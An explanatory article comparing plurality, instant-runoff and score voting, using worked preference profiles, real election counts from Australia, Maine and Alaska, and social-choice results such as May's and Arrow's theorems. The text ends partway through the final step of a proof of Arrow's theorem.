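# Instant-Runoff, Score and Plurality Voting: How They Compare and Why the Method Changes the Winner

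## How plurality, instant-runoff and score voting work

A voting method specifies what voters can mark on their ballots and how officials use those ballots to determine the winner. The usual method for filling a single office, such as mayor or the seat for one parliamentary district, is plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Critics of plurality have proposed many replacements. Two of the best known are instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates, and score voting, in which they grade them. The same voters, with the same opinions, can elect different winners under the three methods.

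### Plurality voting

A plurality winner does not need a majority (more than half of the votes). With four candidates, 26 per cent can be enough. Under Maine's election code, as given in FindLaw's *Determination of election*, most offices go to whoever "receives a plurality of the votes cast", provided at least one person has voted for that office. Plurality voting is also commonly called first-past-the-post, which is slightly misleading because candidates do not have to pass a fixed share of the vote.

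If two candidates tie for first place, officials need another rule. According to the Maine Municipal Association's *Tie Votes*, Maine towns that vote by secret ballot hold a separate run-off election unless all but one of the tied candidates withdraw.

A plurality ballot records one name, so two voters who choose A cast identical ballots, even if one would happily settle for B and the other loathes B.

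### Instant-runoff voting

Under instant-runoff voting (IRV), voters number the candidates in order of preference. A count by hand goes like this:

1. Sort the ballots by first choice. A candidate with more than half of them wins.
2. If nobody has more than half, eliminate the candidate with the fewest ballots, and move each of those ballots to the next candidate on it who is still in the race.
3. Repeat until somebody has more than half of the ballots still counting.

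A worked count of 100,000 ballots appears in ECANZ's *Preferential Voting Systems* (ECANZ is the joint council of the Australian and New Zealand electoral authorities):

| Candidate | First count | From Lee | Second count | From Jo | Third count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | 33,000 | +7,000 | 40,000 | +6,000 | 46,000 |
| Paul | 30,000 | +5,000 | 35,000 | +19,000 | 54,000 |
| Jo | 21,000 | +4,000 | 25,000 | out | |
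| Lee | 16,000 | out | | | |

Sally leads the first two counts and would have won under plurality. Paul overtakes her at the end because the ballots in Jo's pile favour him over Sally by about three to one. In a real election, in the Tasmanian district of Denison in 2010, the independent Andrew Wilkie won from third place. He had 21.26 per cent of first choices, against 35.79 for the Labor candidate and 22.65 for the Liberal, and won on the fourth count by 33,217 votes to 31,642, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *How the House of Representatives result is determined*.

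All this assumes that voters rank enough candidates. In elections to Australia's House of Representatives, they must number every candidate, so a ballot can always transfer to one who is still in the race. Elsewhere ranking is optional. The Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Information* tells voters to rank "as many or as few candidates as you like". Once every candidate a voter ranked is out of the race, the ballot stops counting and is usually called "exhausted", or "inactive" in Alaska's statute.

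Exhausted ballots can decide an election. Suppose that 100 people vote, and that A has 45 first choices, B has 35 and C has 20. C is eliminated. Eight of C's supporters ranked B second, and the other twelve ranked nobody else, so their ballots are exhausted. A beats B by 45 to 43, which is a majority of the 88 ballots still counting but not of the 100 people who voted. If those twelve had ranked B second, B would have won by 55 to 45.

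Marking errors also exhaust ballots. The Maine Legislature's *Determination of winner in election for an office elected by ranked-choice voting* and the Alaska statute on FindLaw have nearly the same rules. A ballot drops out when the count reaches a rank that the voter gave to two candidates, or when it reaches two blank ranks in a row. Officials skip a single blank. Under the regulation in Justia's *Vote Counting Procedures*, Maine's officials also ignore a repeated ranking of the same candidate and go on to the next name.

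The two states differ on when a candidate wins outright. In Maine, a candidate needs first place on more than half of all ballots cast for the office, including those with a blank first rank. In Alaska, more than half of the active ballots is enough. The difference affects how long the count runs but not who wins, because a candidate with more than half of the active ballots stays ahead whatever happens to the rest.

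Both states break a tie for last place by lot. In Alaska, the elections director flips a coin, draws a name or draws straws. The draw can matter a lot because the tied candidates' supporters may have different second choices. Ties in the final round seem rare. When one occurred in a Maine city race in 2021, Chris Hughes of the Ranked Choice Voting Center told the Sun Journal that it was the first he knew of in over 400 American ranked-choice elections.

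IRV is usually called ranked-choice voting in the United States, preferential voting in Australia and the alternative vote in Britain. The American term is the least precise. Ballotpedia's *Academic studies on ranked choice voting (RCV)* treats IRV as one of several forms of ranked-choice voting, and the most common one in the United States. *Where is ranked choice voting used?*, by the advocacy group FairVote, also applies the term to elections with several winners, such as those for the Australian Senate, and to the Borda count, in which each rank is worth a fixed number of points. A finding about "ranked-choice voting" may therefore concern a rule other than IRV.

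### Score voting and approval voting

Under score voting, each voter gives each candidate a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 5, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Voters may give two candidates the same number, and they can choose how far apart to score candidates. In the Borda count, by contrast, a candidate's place in the ranking fixes the points, as EPFL's *Score voting* explains. If candidates tie for the highest total, a separate rule must break the tie, as under plurality.

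Score voting needs a rule for candidates whom some voters leave blank. Officials can count a blank as zero, or they can leave it out and compare averages. *Blanks (Xs)*, a page on a campaign site for range voting, gives an example in which five voters score Alice 9, 15, blank, 72 and blank on a scale of 0 to 99. Her average is 32 if the blanks are left out and 19.2 if they count as zeros.

The campaigners prefer to leave blanks out of the average, so that a voter who knows nothing about Alice neither helps nor harms her. But a candidate unknown to everyone except a few adoring friends would then have a nearly perfect average. Another page on the site, *Why the "quorum rule"*, concedes that plain averaging would always elect an unknown write-in candidate if one existed. The proposed fix is to bar anyone whose total is less than half of the largest total. The campaigners also argue that the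 danger is small in practice, because voters in their own 2004 exit poll gave over 70 per cent more zeros than blanks. One small poll by advocates is weak evidence for that. Organisations that use score voting can avoid the problem by counting blanks as zeros, as the Fedora software community did, according to the project's page *"No opinion" option not available in voting tool*.

"Range voting" usually means the same thing as score voting. "Evaluative voting" may mean any grading of candidates, or grading on a particular scale. The economist Claude Hillinger, quoted in Electowiki's *Score voting*, reserved "range voting" for scores that can be any number within an interval and "evaluative voting" for the grades −1, 0 and 1.

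Approval voting is score voting with only two grades, 0 and 1. Voters mark as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins. The ballot looks like a plurality ballot without the limit of one name. Voters cannot show that they prefer one approved candidate to another.

A ranked ballot records the order of a voter's preferences, and a score ballot also records their strength, though it may contain ties. Anyone with a full set of score ballots without ties could work out the rankings, and from those the first choices, but not the reverse. The extra information is worth having only if the scores are meaningful, and theorists disagree about whether they are.

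### Yardsticks for judging a winner

Theorists have argued over who ought to win since the eighteenth century, when two Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, took opposite sides, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* recounts. The usual starting point is a preference profile, a table of how many voters hold each ranking. Here is one for 100 voters:

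| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

A wins under plurality with 40 votes. In two-way contests on the same ballots, B would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 75 to 25, so B is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat each of the others one-on-one. A would lose to both B and C by 60 to 40, so A is the Condorcet loser. Plurality can therefore elect a candidate who would lose every two-way race. IRV cannot, because its winner always beats at least one opponent in the last round. In this profile, IRV eliminates C first and B wins.

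A Condorcet winner may not exist, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A Condorcet method is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Eric Maskin, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, argues in a primer for the University of Chicago that Condorcet voting is better than plurality, run-offs and ranked-choice voting, partly because it respects the will of the majority.

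Another standard is social utility, the total benefit that all voters would get from a candidate's victory. It gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones. Score voting is meant to measure social utility directly, but this works only if voters use the scale the same way, so that a 4 from one voter represents the same benefit as a 4 from another. Nobody can tell from the ballots whether they do.

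The two standards can conflict even in an election with only two candidates. Suppose 100 voters score A and B from 0 to 5. Fifty-one give A 5 and B 4, and the other 49 give A 0 and B 5. A majority prefers A, so A is the Condorcet winner and wins under both plurality and IRV. But B wins under score voting, with (51 × 4) + (49 × 5) = 449 points to A's 51 × 5 = 255.

Defenders of majority rule will object that A lost even though 51 voters preferred A and only 49 preferred B. Defenders of social utility will answer that B's victory leaves each of the 51 one point worse off and each of the 49 five points better off. The result also depends on the majority reporting a mild preference as mild. If all 51 had given B a 0, A would have won by 255 to 245. At least 49 of them would have had to do this to change the result.

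### Two candidates and May's theorem

With only two candidates, plurality and IRV are the same rule. There is nobody to eliminate, and whoever has more first choices wins. A theorem singles this rule out. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions:

- It always gives a definite result, which may be a tie.
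- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats both options alike.
- It responds to voters: if the result is a tie and one voter shifts towards x, x wins, and a shift towards x never costs x a victory.

The proof starts from the condition that all voters count alike, so only the number on each side can matter. If the numbers are equal, swapping the names of x and y leaves them equal, yet a rule that treats the options alike must then reverse its result. The only result that is its own reverse is a tie, so equal numbers must produce a tie. If one more voter then favours x, x wins by the last condition, and further support cannot undo that.

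May's theorem does not rule out score voting, because May let each voter report only a preference between two candidates or indifference, not the strength of the preference. Hansen (2009), in slides with the same title as May's paper, writes each voter's input as 1 for preferring x, −1 for preferring y and 0 for indifference. If voters may submit grades instead, score voting also meets May's conditions, as WordDisk's *May's Theorem* points out. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for majority rule only if one first agrees that the strength of preferences should not count. Score voting agrees with majority rule when every voter gives one candidate the top grade and the other the bottom grade. There is no similarly simple result for three or more candidates, and Arrow's theorem puts limits on every rule that works from rankings.

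### Where each rule is in use

Plurality is the most common voting rule (Stairs, 2024, *What Counts as the Best Way to Count Votes?*). Britain, Canada and India use it to elect their lower houses, and the United States uses it for most elected offices.

Australians have elected their House of Representatives by IRV for more than a century, and the Irish elect their president the same way. In March 2026, FairVote counted 49 U.S. jurisdictions that used ranked-choice voting or had adopted it for coming elections, including Maine, Alaska, 36 cities and 3 counties. Mantell (2026) reports in *Ranked Choice Voting Continues Momentum on Election Day 2026*, a FairVote press release, that voters in those two states and in 14 cities and counties cast ranked ballots in the November 2026 elections. Longmont, Colorado, adopted the method the same day, and Honolulu rejected it.

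Alaskans elect their state legislators, governor and members of Congress by instant-runoff voting. In November they rejected a proposal to repeal the system. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) reported an unofficial count of 53.52 to 46.48 per cent. Voters' lower rankings often go unused. In the same count, for example, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins had 50.81 per cent of first choices for governor, enough to win without any transfers.

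Score voting is very rare in public elections. Even approval voting, its two-grade form, is barely used. Ballotpedia's *Ranked choice voting* listed St. Louis, Missouri, as the only American locality with approval voting in September 2025. Fargo, North Dakota, had adopted it in 2018, but the state later banned it. Latvian voters can mark a plus beside a candidate's name, strike it out or leave it unmarked, which amounts to three grades. But they can grade only the candidates on one party's list, and the grades matter only after the parties have divided the seats in proportion to their votes. Longer scales are found mostly in private organizations such as the Fedora Project and the German Pirate Party, whose Bavarian branch has graded its parliamentary candidates from 0 to 10.

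## Why the same voters can produce three different winners

Take the 100 voters from the earlier preference profile and change one thing: A's 40 supporters now rank C second instead of B.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

A still wins under plurality, with 40 votes to 35 for B and 25 for C. B still wins under IRV, because C is eliminated first and all 25 of C's ballots transfer to B, who then beats A by 60 to 40. But the Condorcet winner has changed from B to C, who would beat A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35. Two-way contests therefore rank the candidates C, B, A, the reverse of their order by first choices.

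Borda noticed in 1784 that plurality can elect the Condorcet loser, the candidate who would lose to every other candidate head to head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters. Eight rank A first, seven rank B first and six rank C first, so A wins under plurality, although B and C would each beat A by 13 to 8. IRV elects B from the same ballots, even though C would beat B by 13 to 8.

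The table above uses only three of the six possible rankings, but the winners can differ even when all six appear. *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a profile with all six rankings and some bullet votes, which name only one candidate. Again, A wins under plurality, B wins under IRV and C is the Condorcet winner.

Different voting rules usually pick the same winner. A candidate with more than half of the first choices wins under plurality, IRV and every Condorcet method, so these rules can disagree only when nobody has a majority. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) compared the winners that several rules pick from the same ballots. Two rules picked the same winner in 74 to 96 per cent of elections, depending on the pair.

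### Any of the three can win under score voting

Rankings alone do not determine who wins under score voting. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 5, and all 100 voters give their favourite 5 and their last choice 0. The result then depends on the score they give their second choice.

| A's and B's supporters give C | C's supporters give B | A's total | B's total | C's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
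| 3 | 2 | 200 | 225 | 350 | C |
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 225 | 200 | B |
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 175 | 125 | A |

A's total stays at 200 because nobody ranks A second. C's total rises by 75 for every extra point the other candidates' supporters each give C. If they each give C a 3, C wins even when C's own supporters give B a 4.

In the last row everyone casts a bullet vote, and score voting gives the same result as plurality. Those ballots don't record second choices. If voters instead gave their second choice a single point on a scale from 0 to 99, the ballots would preserve the whole ranking and A would still win, with 3,960 points to B's 3,490 and C's 2,550.

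### What each rule leaves out

A plurality count uses only first choices. IRV collects all 100 second choices but in this election uses only 25 of them. Officials never look at the second choices of A's and B's supporters, because A and B are both still in the race in the last round, so 40 voters could change their second choice from B to C without altering the IRV count. Suppose A's supporters ranked B second and B's supporters ranked A second. C would then be the last choice of 75 voters, but the count would still be 40, 35 and 25, then 60 to 40 for B, so an IRV count cannot distinguish a C whom nearly everyone accepts from a C whom three-quarters of the voters like least.

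The order of elimination determines which second choices count, and changing a few first choices can change that order. If six of B's supporters had ranked C above B, C would have had 31 first choices and B 29. B would have been eliminated first, B's ballots would have passed to C, and C would have beaten A by 60 to 40.

A score count adds up every number on every ballot, but different voters choose those numbers in different ways. There are 216 ways to score three candidates from 0 to 5, and 20 of them fit the ranking A, C, B. A voter with that ranking could give C a 4 or a 1. Each voter has to find a way to translate a preference into grades, which *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) calls the calibration problem.

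FairVote's *Alternatives to RCV* gives an extreme example in which voters score two candidates from 0 to 99. Ninety-eight voters, who think little of either candidate, give A 1 point and B none, and the other two give B 99 points and A none. B wins by 198 points to 98, although 98 per cent of the voters prefer A.

The mathematicians Saari and Van Newenhizen (1985) made the most sweeping version of this complaint in *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting*. Their example has 15 voters with the same three rankings as in the table above, held by six, five and four voters. Under approval voting, A always gets six votes. B gets between five and nine, depending on how many of C's supporters also approve of B, and C gets between four and 15. Any of the three can win, and five of the six orders of finish are possible. All six would be possible if each group were twice as large.

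They then proved that, for any number of candidates from three up, there are electorates whose rankings can produce every order of finish. The theorem covers every rule that gives voters at least two really different ways of turning a ranking into points, which includes score voting. An approval vote with three candidates and six voters, one for each possible ranking, shows the idea of the proof. If the voters approve only their favourites, each candidate gets two votes. Each candidate is also second on two ballots. So if both voters who rank Y second also approve of Y, and one of the two who rank Z second also approves of Z, the result is Y 4, Z 3 and X 2. Since X, Y and Z can be any of the candidates, any order is possible.

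Saari and Van Newenhizen concluded that approval voting was worse than plurality and recommended the Borda count. In *The responsiveness of approval voting* (1988), Brams, Fishburn and Merrill replied that letting voters with the same ranking mark their ballots differently is a virtue, because it lets the strength of their preferences affect the result. If one electorate likes its second choices much more than another does, the two have different opinions even if their rankings match, so it isn't odd for them to elect different people.

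Some differences in scores come from the scale rather than from voters' opinions. In an experiment by Baujard and colleagues at five polling stations during the 2012 French presidential election, voters graded the ten candidates from 0 to 2 in one town and from −1 to 1 in another. Although the two scales differ only by a constant, voters distributed their grades differently, and the effect varied by candidate, apparently because a negative grade feels like a condemnation. The towns had different politics, so the researchers weighted the ballots to match the national result. They found no comparable difference between a scale from 0 to 2 and one from 0 to 20.

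IRV has a milder form of the same problem, because exhausted ballots can change its winner. *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems* (Saari and Newenhizen, 1988) includes incomplete rankings in its criticism. In the 100-voter example, A beats B by 40 to 39 if only four of C's 25 supporters list a second choice. C still cannot win, because C has the fewest first choices and leaving out lower choices does not change that. With the rankings fixed, then, score voting can elect any of the three candidates, IRV can elect A or B, and plurality can elect only A.

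### The geometry of the center squeeze

The 100 voters' preferences fit a line with A at one end, B at the other and C between them, and nobody ranks C last. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, meaning that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction.

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. According to the University of Chicago primer, this candidate beats any rival to the right because the median voter and everyone further left, who together make up more than half the electorate, support the candidate. The same reasoning applies to rivals to the left. In the example, A's 40 supporters come first along the line, then C's 25 and then B's 35, so the voters in the middle support C.

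IRV can still eliminate C because rivals on both sides take most of the first choices, an effect called the center squeeze. *Ranked Choice Voting And the Center Squeeze* (2023) defines it as the elimination of a Condorcet winner who has broad second-choice support but too few first choices, and finds an instance in Alaska's 2022 special election.

In a simple example of this squeeze, voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and rank three candidates, at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, by distance. Voters divide at the midpoint between neighbouring candidates, so the middle candidate gets the first choices of those from 0.425 to 0.575, or 15 per cent, and each rival gets 42.5 per cent. The middle candidate would beat either rival head to head with 57.5 per cent. But IRV eliminates the middle candidate first, and the other two tie. If the left-hand candidate moves slightly inwards, to 0.36, that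 candidate wins with 50.5 per cent.

| Rivals' positions | First choices for the middle candidate | First choices for each rival | Middle candidate's share against one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 25% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 15% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

With rivals at c and 1 − c, the middle candidate has a share of 1/2 − c and each rival has 1/4 + c/2. These shares are equal when c is 1/6, so the rivals squeeze out the middle candidate only if they are closer to the center than 1/6 and 5/6.

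Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) generalized this tipping point in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*. If voters are spread evenly and at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner comes from that range, however many candidates there are. When only one candidate in the range remains, with rivals on both sides, the gap between the nearest rivals is more than two-thirds of the line. The candidate gets half of that gap, which is more than a third of the votes. The others share less than two-thirds, so at least one of them has fewer votes than the candidate in the range, and one of the others is eliminated. Once rivals remain on only one side, the candidate in the range has a majority.

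Plurality offers no such protection. Tomlinson and colleagues showed that a candidate anywhere on the line except its very ends can win under plurality if enough others crowd together elsewhere. Suppose five candidates stand at 0.1, 0.4, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9. Their shares of first choices are 25, 22.5, 15, 17.5 and 20 per cent, so the candidate at 0.1 wins under plurality. IRV eliminates the candidates at 0.55, 0.9 and 0.1, in that order, and the one at 0.4 then beats the one at 0.7 by 55 to 45. IRV keeps out the extreme candidate, but the first candidate it eliminates, at 0.55, is the Condorcet winner.

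This protection holds only in one dimension. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025) places voters evenly over a square, with one candidate at the center and four more to the left, right, top and bottom. If each of the four stands a tenth of the square's width from the nearest edge, the central candidate gets 16 per cent of first choices and the others get 21 per cent each. On a line, with two rivals the same distance from the ends, the middle candidate would get 40 per cent. The paper also proves that, unlike the middle two-thirds of the line, no region smaller than the whole square guarantees a winner from inside it.

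Score voting can also make the middle candidate lose if voters give their second choices low scores. Suppose the candidates are at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, and every voter gives 5 points to their favourite and 0 to their last choice. If second choices get 2 points, the middle candidate wins with an average of 2.45, against about 2.28 for each rival. If they get only 1 point, the middle candidate loses with an average of 1.6, against 2.2 for each rival.

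### Broad support against core support

Whether IRV's choice of B is a mistake depends on what one wants from a winner. In the University of Chicago primer, Maskin and Edward Foley, an election-law scholar, appeal both to the will of the majority and to the principle that a compromise is better than either extreme. Both principles favour C, whom 65 of the 100 voters prefer to B. McCune and colleagues call the candidate in C's position arguably the "most deserving". Borda and Condorcet disagreed about other profiles, but both would have chosen C here. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the Borda count gives C 125 points, B 95 and A 80.

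Supporters of IRV sometimes say that its winner has majority support too. According to FairVote's *Ranked choice voting FAQ*, the winner needs a majority over their "strongest opponent" among voters who express a preference. B beats A by 60 to 40, but A would lose to any other candidate, and B would lose to C by 65 to 35. The statement is true only if "strongest opponent" means the opponent who reaches the last round.

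FairVote's *Alternatives to RCV* makes a better argument, which is that a Condorcet winner with very few first choices should sometimes lose because leading and representing people takes a base of real supporters. It also warns that Condorcet methods encourage candidates to be inoffensive instead of taking strong positions. These arguments are persuasive against a candidate whom nobody ranks first, but less so against C, who is the favourite of a quarter of the voters. And if first choices were all that mattered, A would have a better claim than B.

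*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) offers a more careful defence. Two of its four authors were at FairVote. The paper distinguishes broad support from core support. Broad support counts every ballot in every two-way contest, while core support leaves out voters who prefer another major candidate to both of the two being compared. A candidate is "major" in that contest if they finish no lower than the lower-placed of the two.

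IRV's finishing order in the example is B, A, C. In the contest between B and C, A is therefore a major candidate, so A's supporters have no say and B wins by 35 to 25. In the contest between B and A, C is a minor candidate, so C's supporters have a say and B wins by 60 to 40. On this view, B beats everyone. The disagreement over B and C is thus about whether A's 40 supporters should help choose between two candidates when they would rather have neither.

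Hyman and colleagues argue that A's supporters should sometimes have no say in whether B or C wins, and they appeal to freedom of association. Members of a party can choose their candidate in a primary without interference from the other party's voters. If B and C belong to one party and A to another, the 60 voters who support B or C might claim the same right. But a primary only picks a nominee, whereas this election fills an office whose holder will also govern A's supporters. It is hard to see why they should lose their say over which of two opponents governs them merely because their own candidate did well enough to reach the last round. Hyman and colleagues accept that one cannot tell from ranked ballots alone when the argument applies.

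They also prove that IRV is the only rule that satisfies their core support criterion. This adds little to the case for IRV, because under the criterion a rule's own finishing order determines whose ballots count, and they show that the criterion is equivalent to IRV. Someone who doubts that A's supporters should be left out has no independent reason to accept the criterion.

Both sides also have to guess how much the 75 voters who rank C second like C. If scores measure benefit, a 3 from each of them means C is a real compromise, with a total of 350 to B's 225. A 1 from each means C is only the lesser evil, with a total of 200, below B's.

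## Spoiler candidates and Arrow's theorem

In the election with 100 voters, 40 rank the candidates A, C, B, another 35 rank them B, C, A, and the last 25 rank them C, B, A. The winner depends on who else is running. Suppose one candidate withdraws and the voters' opinions stay the same:

| Who withdraws | Plurality winner | IRV winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | B |
| A | C | C |
| B | C | C |
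| C | B | B |

A spoiler is a losing candidate whose removal would change who wins. Under plurality, A wins but would lose by 60 to 40 to either B or C if the other withdrew, so B and C are both spoilers. Under IRV, A is the spoiler, because B wins but would lose to C by 65 to 35 if A withdrew. A Condorcet method would elect C and have no spoiler, because C beats each rival one-on-one whoever else is running.

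Economists usually discuss spoilers in terms of a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that the way a voting rule ranks candidates X and Y depend only on how each voter ranks X against Y. If voters change their opinions of other candidates but each keeps the same preference between X and Y, the rule must still rank X and Y the same way.

Plurality fails this test if six of C's supporters start to prefer B to C. B then has 41 votes and overtakes A, who has 40, even though no voter has changed their preference between A and B. IRV fails it if eight of A's supporters start to prefer C to A. The first choices are then 35 for B, 33 for C and 32 for A, so IRV eliminates A, and C beats B by 65 to 35. The winner changes from B to C even though no voter has changed their preference between them.

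These are changes of opinion, not withdrawals, but under plurality and IRV a candidate's withdrawal has the same effect as every voter ranking that candidate last. A candidate ranked last on every ballot gets no first choices and so doesn't affect the count. Any spoiler under either rule therefore shows that the rule violates independence.

The economist Kenneth Arrow, who made the condition famous, defended it with the case of a candidate who dies after the polls close. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that nobody's preferences change in this example, whereas Arrow's condition compares cases in which they do. It also reports an objection from Gerry Mackie about the word "irrelevant". In the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions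 of Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether Gore should rank above Bush. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and it is less obvious that a voting rule should ignore where voters ranked him.

### Near-identical candidates

A weaker condition deals only with candidates whom voters rank next to each other. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, begins with his own election as class treasurer at age 12. His opponent was Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, he would have lost a two-way race by 23 to 13, and he would also have lost under IRV, because Charlotte's 11 ballots would have passed to Michelle.

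Tideman calls two or more candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether some member of the group wins or whether any particular outsider wins. Plurality fails this test, as the treasurer's election shows. IRV passes, apart from complications over ties. When it eliminates a clone, that clone's ballots go to another clone if any are left. Once only one clone remains, each remaining candidate has the same ballots as if the other clones had never stood.

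The argument depends on voters ranking all the clones. If all of Charlotte's supporters had ranked only Charlotte, their ballots would have been exhausted and Tideman would have won under IRV by 13 to 12.

Clones need not have similar opinions, since the definition refers only to rankings. In the 100-voter election, B and C are clones because every voter ranks A either first or last. Under IRV, one of the two wins whether both run or only one does. But A is not a clone of anyone, so clone independence does not prevent A from changing which of them wins. A rule can therefore satisfy clone independence and still produce a center squeeze.

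The condition also leaves open which clone should win. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, give an example in which A1 and A2 are clones:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A1 | A2 | B | C |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A2 | A1 |
| 3 | C | A2 | A1 | B |

B wins under plurality with four votes, although A1 would win with five if A2 withdrew. IRV eliminates A2 and then C, and A1 beats B by eight to four, as A1 would have without A2. Yet nine of the 12 voters prefer A2 to A1. A party that runs several candidates under IRV does not reduce its chance of winning, but its winner may be less popular than another of its candidates. Berker and colleagues suggest that this risk may help to explain why American parties still hold primaries before IRV elections.

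Clones can also help each other. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A. A wins under the Borda count, by 60 points to 40. If B's party adds a second candidate whom every voter ranks just below B, B wins with 140 points to A's 120.

Approval voting is harder to judge because its ballots contain no rankings. Tideman considers candidates so alike that anyone who approves of one approves of all. Ties aside, the number of such "perfect clones" doesn't affect the result. But if the voters in the treasurer's election had each approved only their favourite, the count would again have been 13, 12 and 11, so approval voting isn't independent of clones in general.

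### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow published his theorem in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), while he was still in his twenties. It concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings into a collective ranking of all the candidates. Under plurality, this could be the order of their vote totals, and under IRV the order in which they finish. In the form now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the conditions are:

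- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Unanimity.** If every voter prefers X to Y, the rule ranks X above Y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks X against Y.
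- **No dictator.** There is no voter whose preference between two candidates always prevails, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all five conditions, so any rule that meets the other four must violate independence. The theorem does not mean that all rules are equally bad, and it does not show how often a violation will change the winner, which has to be studied by recounting real ballots.

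### Where the conflict comes from

Take three voters who rank the candidates as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Majority comparison therefore produces a cycle, although each voter has a consistent ranking. It meets all of Arrow's conditions except social ordering.

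Any rule that follows the majority when only two candidates run, including plurality, IRV and all Condorcet methods, will have a spoiler here, whichever candidate it picks to break the cycle. If A wins, B is a spoiler, because C would beat A by two votes to one if B withdrew. By the same reasoning, C is a spoiler if B wins, and A is a spoiler if C wins.

Perhaps a rule could avoid this by sometimes siding with the minority. D’Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet’s paradox to Arrow*, checks every possibility for three voters, leaving out ties. Under independence, the result for each pair of candidates depends only on which voters are on which side. Unanimity settles the cases in which all three agree, and D'Antoni shows that a rule must also treat every pair of candidates alike if it is never to produce a cycle. The only decisions left are whether voter 1 gets their way when the other two disagree,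 and likewise for voters 2 and 3. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules:

| Voters who get their way when alone | Number of rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Majority rule, which can cycle |
| One | 3 | That voter is a dictator |
| Two | 3 | Can cycle |
| All three | 1 | Minority rule, which can cycle |

Minority rule reverses the cycle above. For the third line of the table, suppose voters 2 and 3 each get their way when the other two voters disagree with them, but voter 1 does not. Let voter 1 rank the candidates C, B, A, voter 2 B, C, A and voter 3 C, A, B. Only voter 3 prefers A to B, so A ranks above B. Only voter 2 prefers B to C, so B ranks above C. All three prefer C to A, so C ranks above A, which completes a cycle. Only the three dictatorships always avoid cycles.

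### A proof for any number of voters

The first proof in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) works for any finite number of voters. It shows that any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator.

1. *If every voter ranks B either first or last, the rule must put B first or last too.* Suppose instead that it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. Let every voter who prefers A to C move C above A, leaving B where it is. Nobody has changed their order of A and B, or of B and C, so by independence the rule must still rank A at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so by unanimity C must rank above A, which is a contradiction.

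2. *Some voter can move B from the bottom to the top.* Start with B last on every ballot, so that the rule puts B last. Now let the voters move B to first place one at a time. When they have all done so, the rule must put B first. At some point one voter's move lifts B off the bottom, and by step 1 B must go straight to the top. Call this person the pivotal voter.

3. *The pivotal voter decides between A and C.* Suppose the pivotal voter ranks A first, B second and C third. Those who moved before the pivotal voter have B first, and those who come later have B last. Apart from that, they can rank A and C as they please. Every voter's order of A and B is the same as just before the pivotal move, when B was at the bottom, so A ranks above B. Every voter's order of B and C is the same as just after the move, when B was at the top, so B ranks above C. It follows that A ranks above C. By independence,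 B's place on the ballots cannot affect this result, so A ranks above C whenever the pivotal voter prefers A to C.

4. *The pivotal voter also decides between B and any other candidate.* Repeat the argument with C in the role of B. It yields a voter who always decides between A and B. But in step 2 the pivotal voter changed the collective order of A and B while everybody else stood still. Nobody else can therefore be the one who decides between them.

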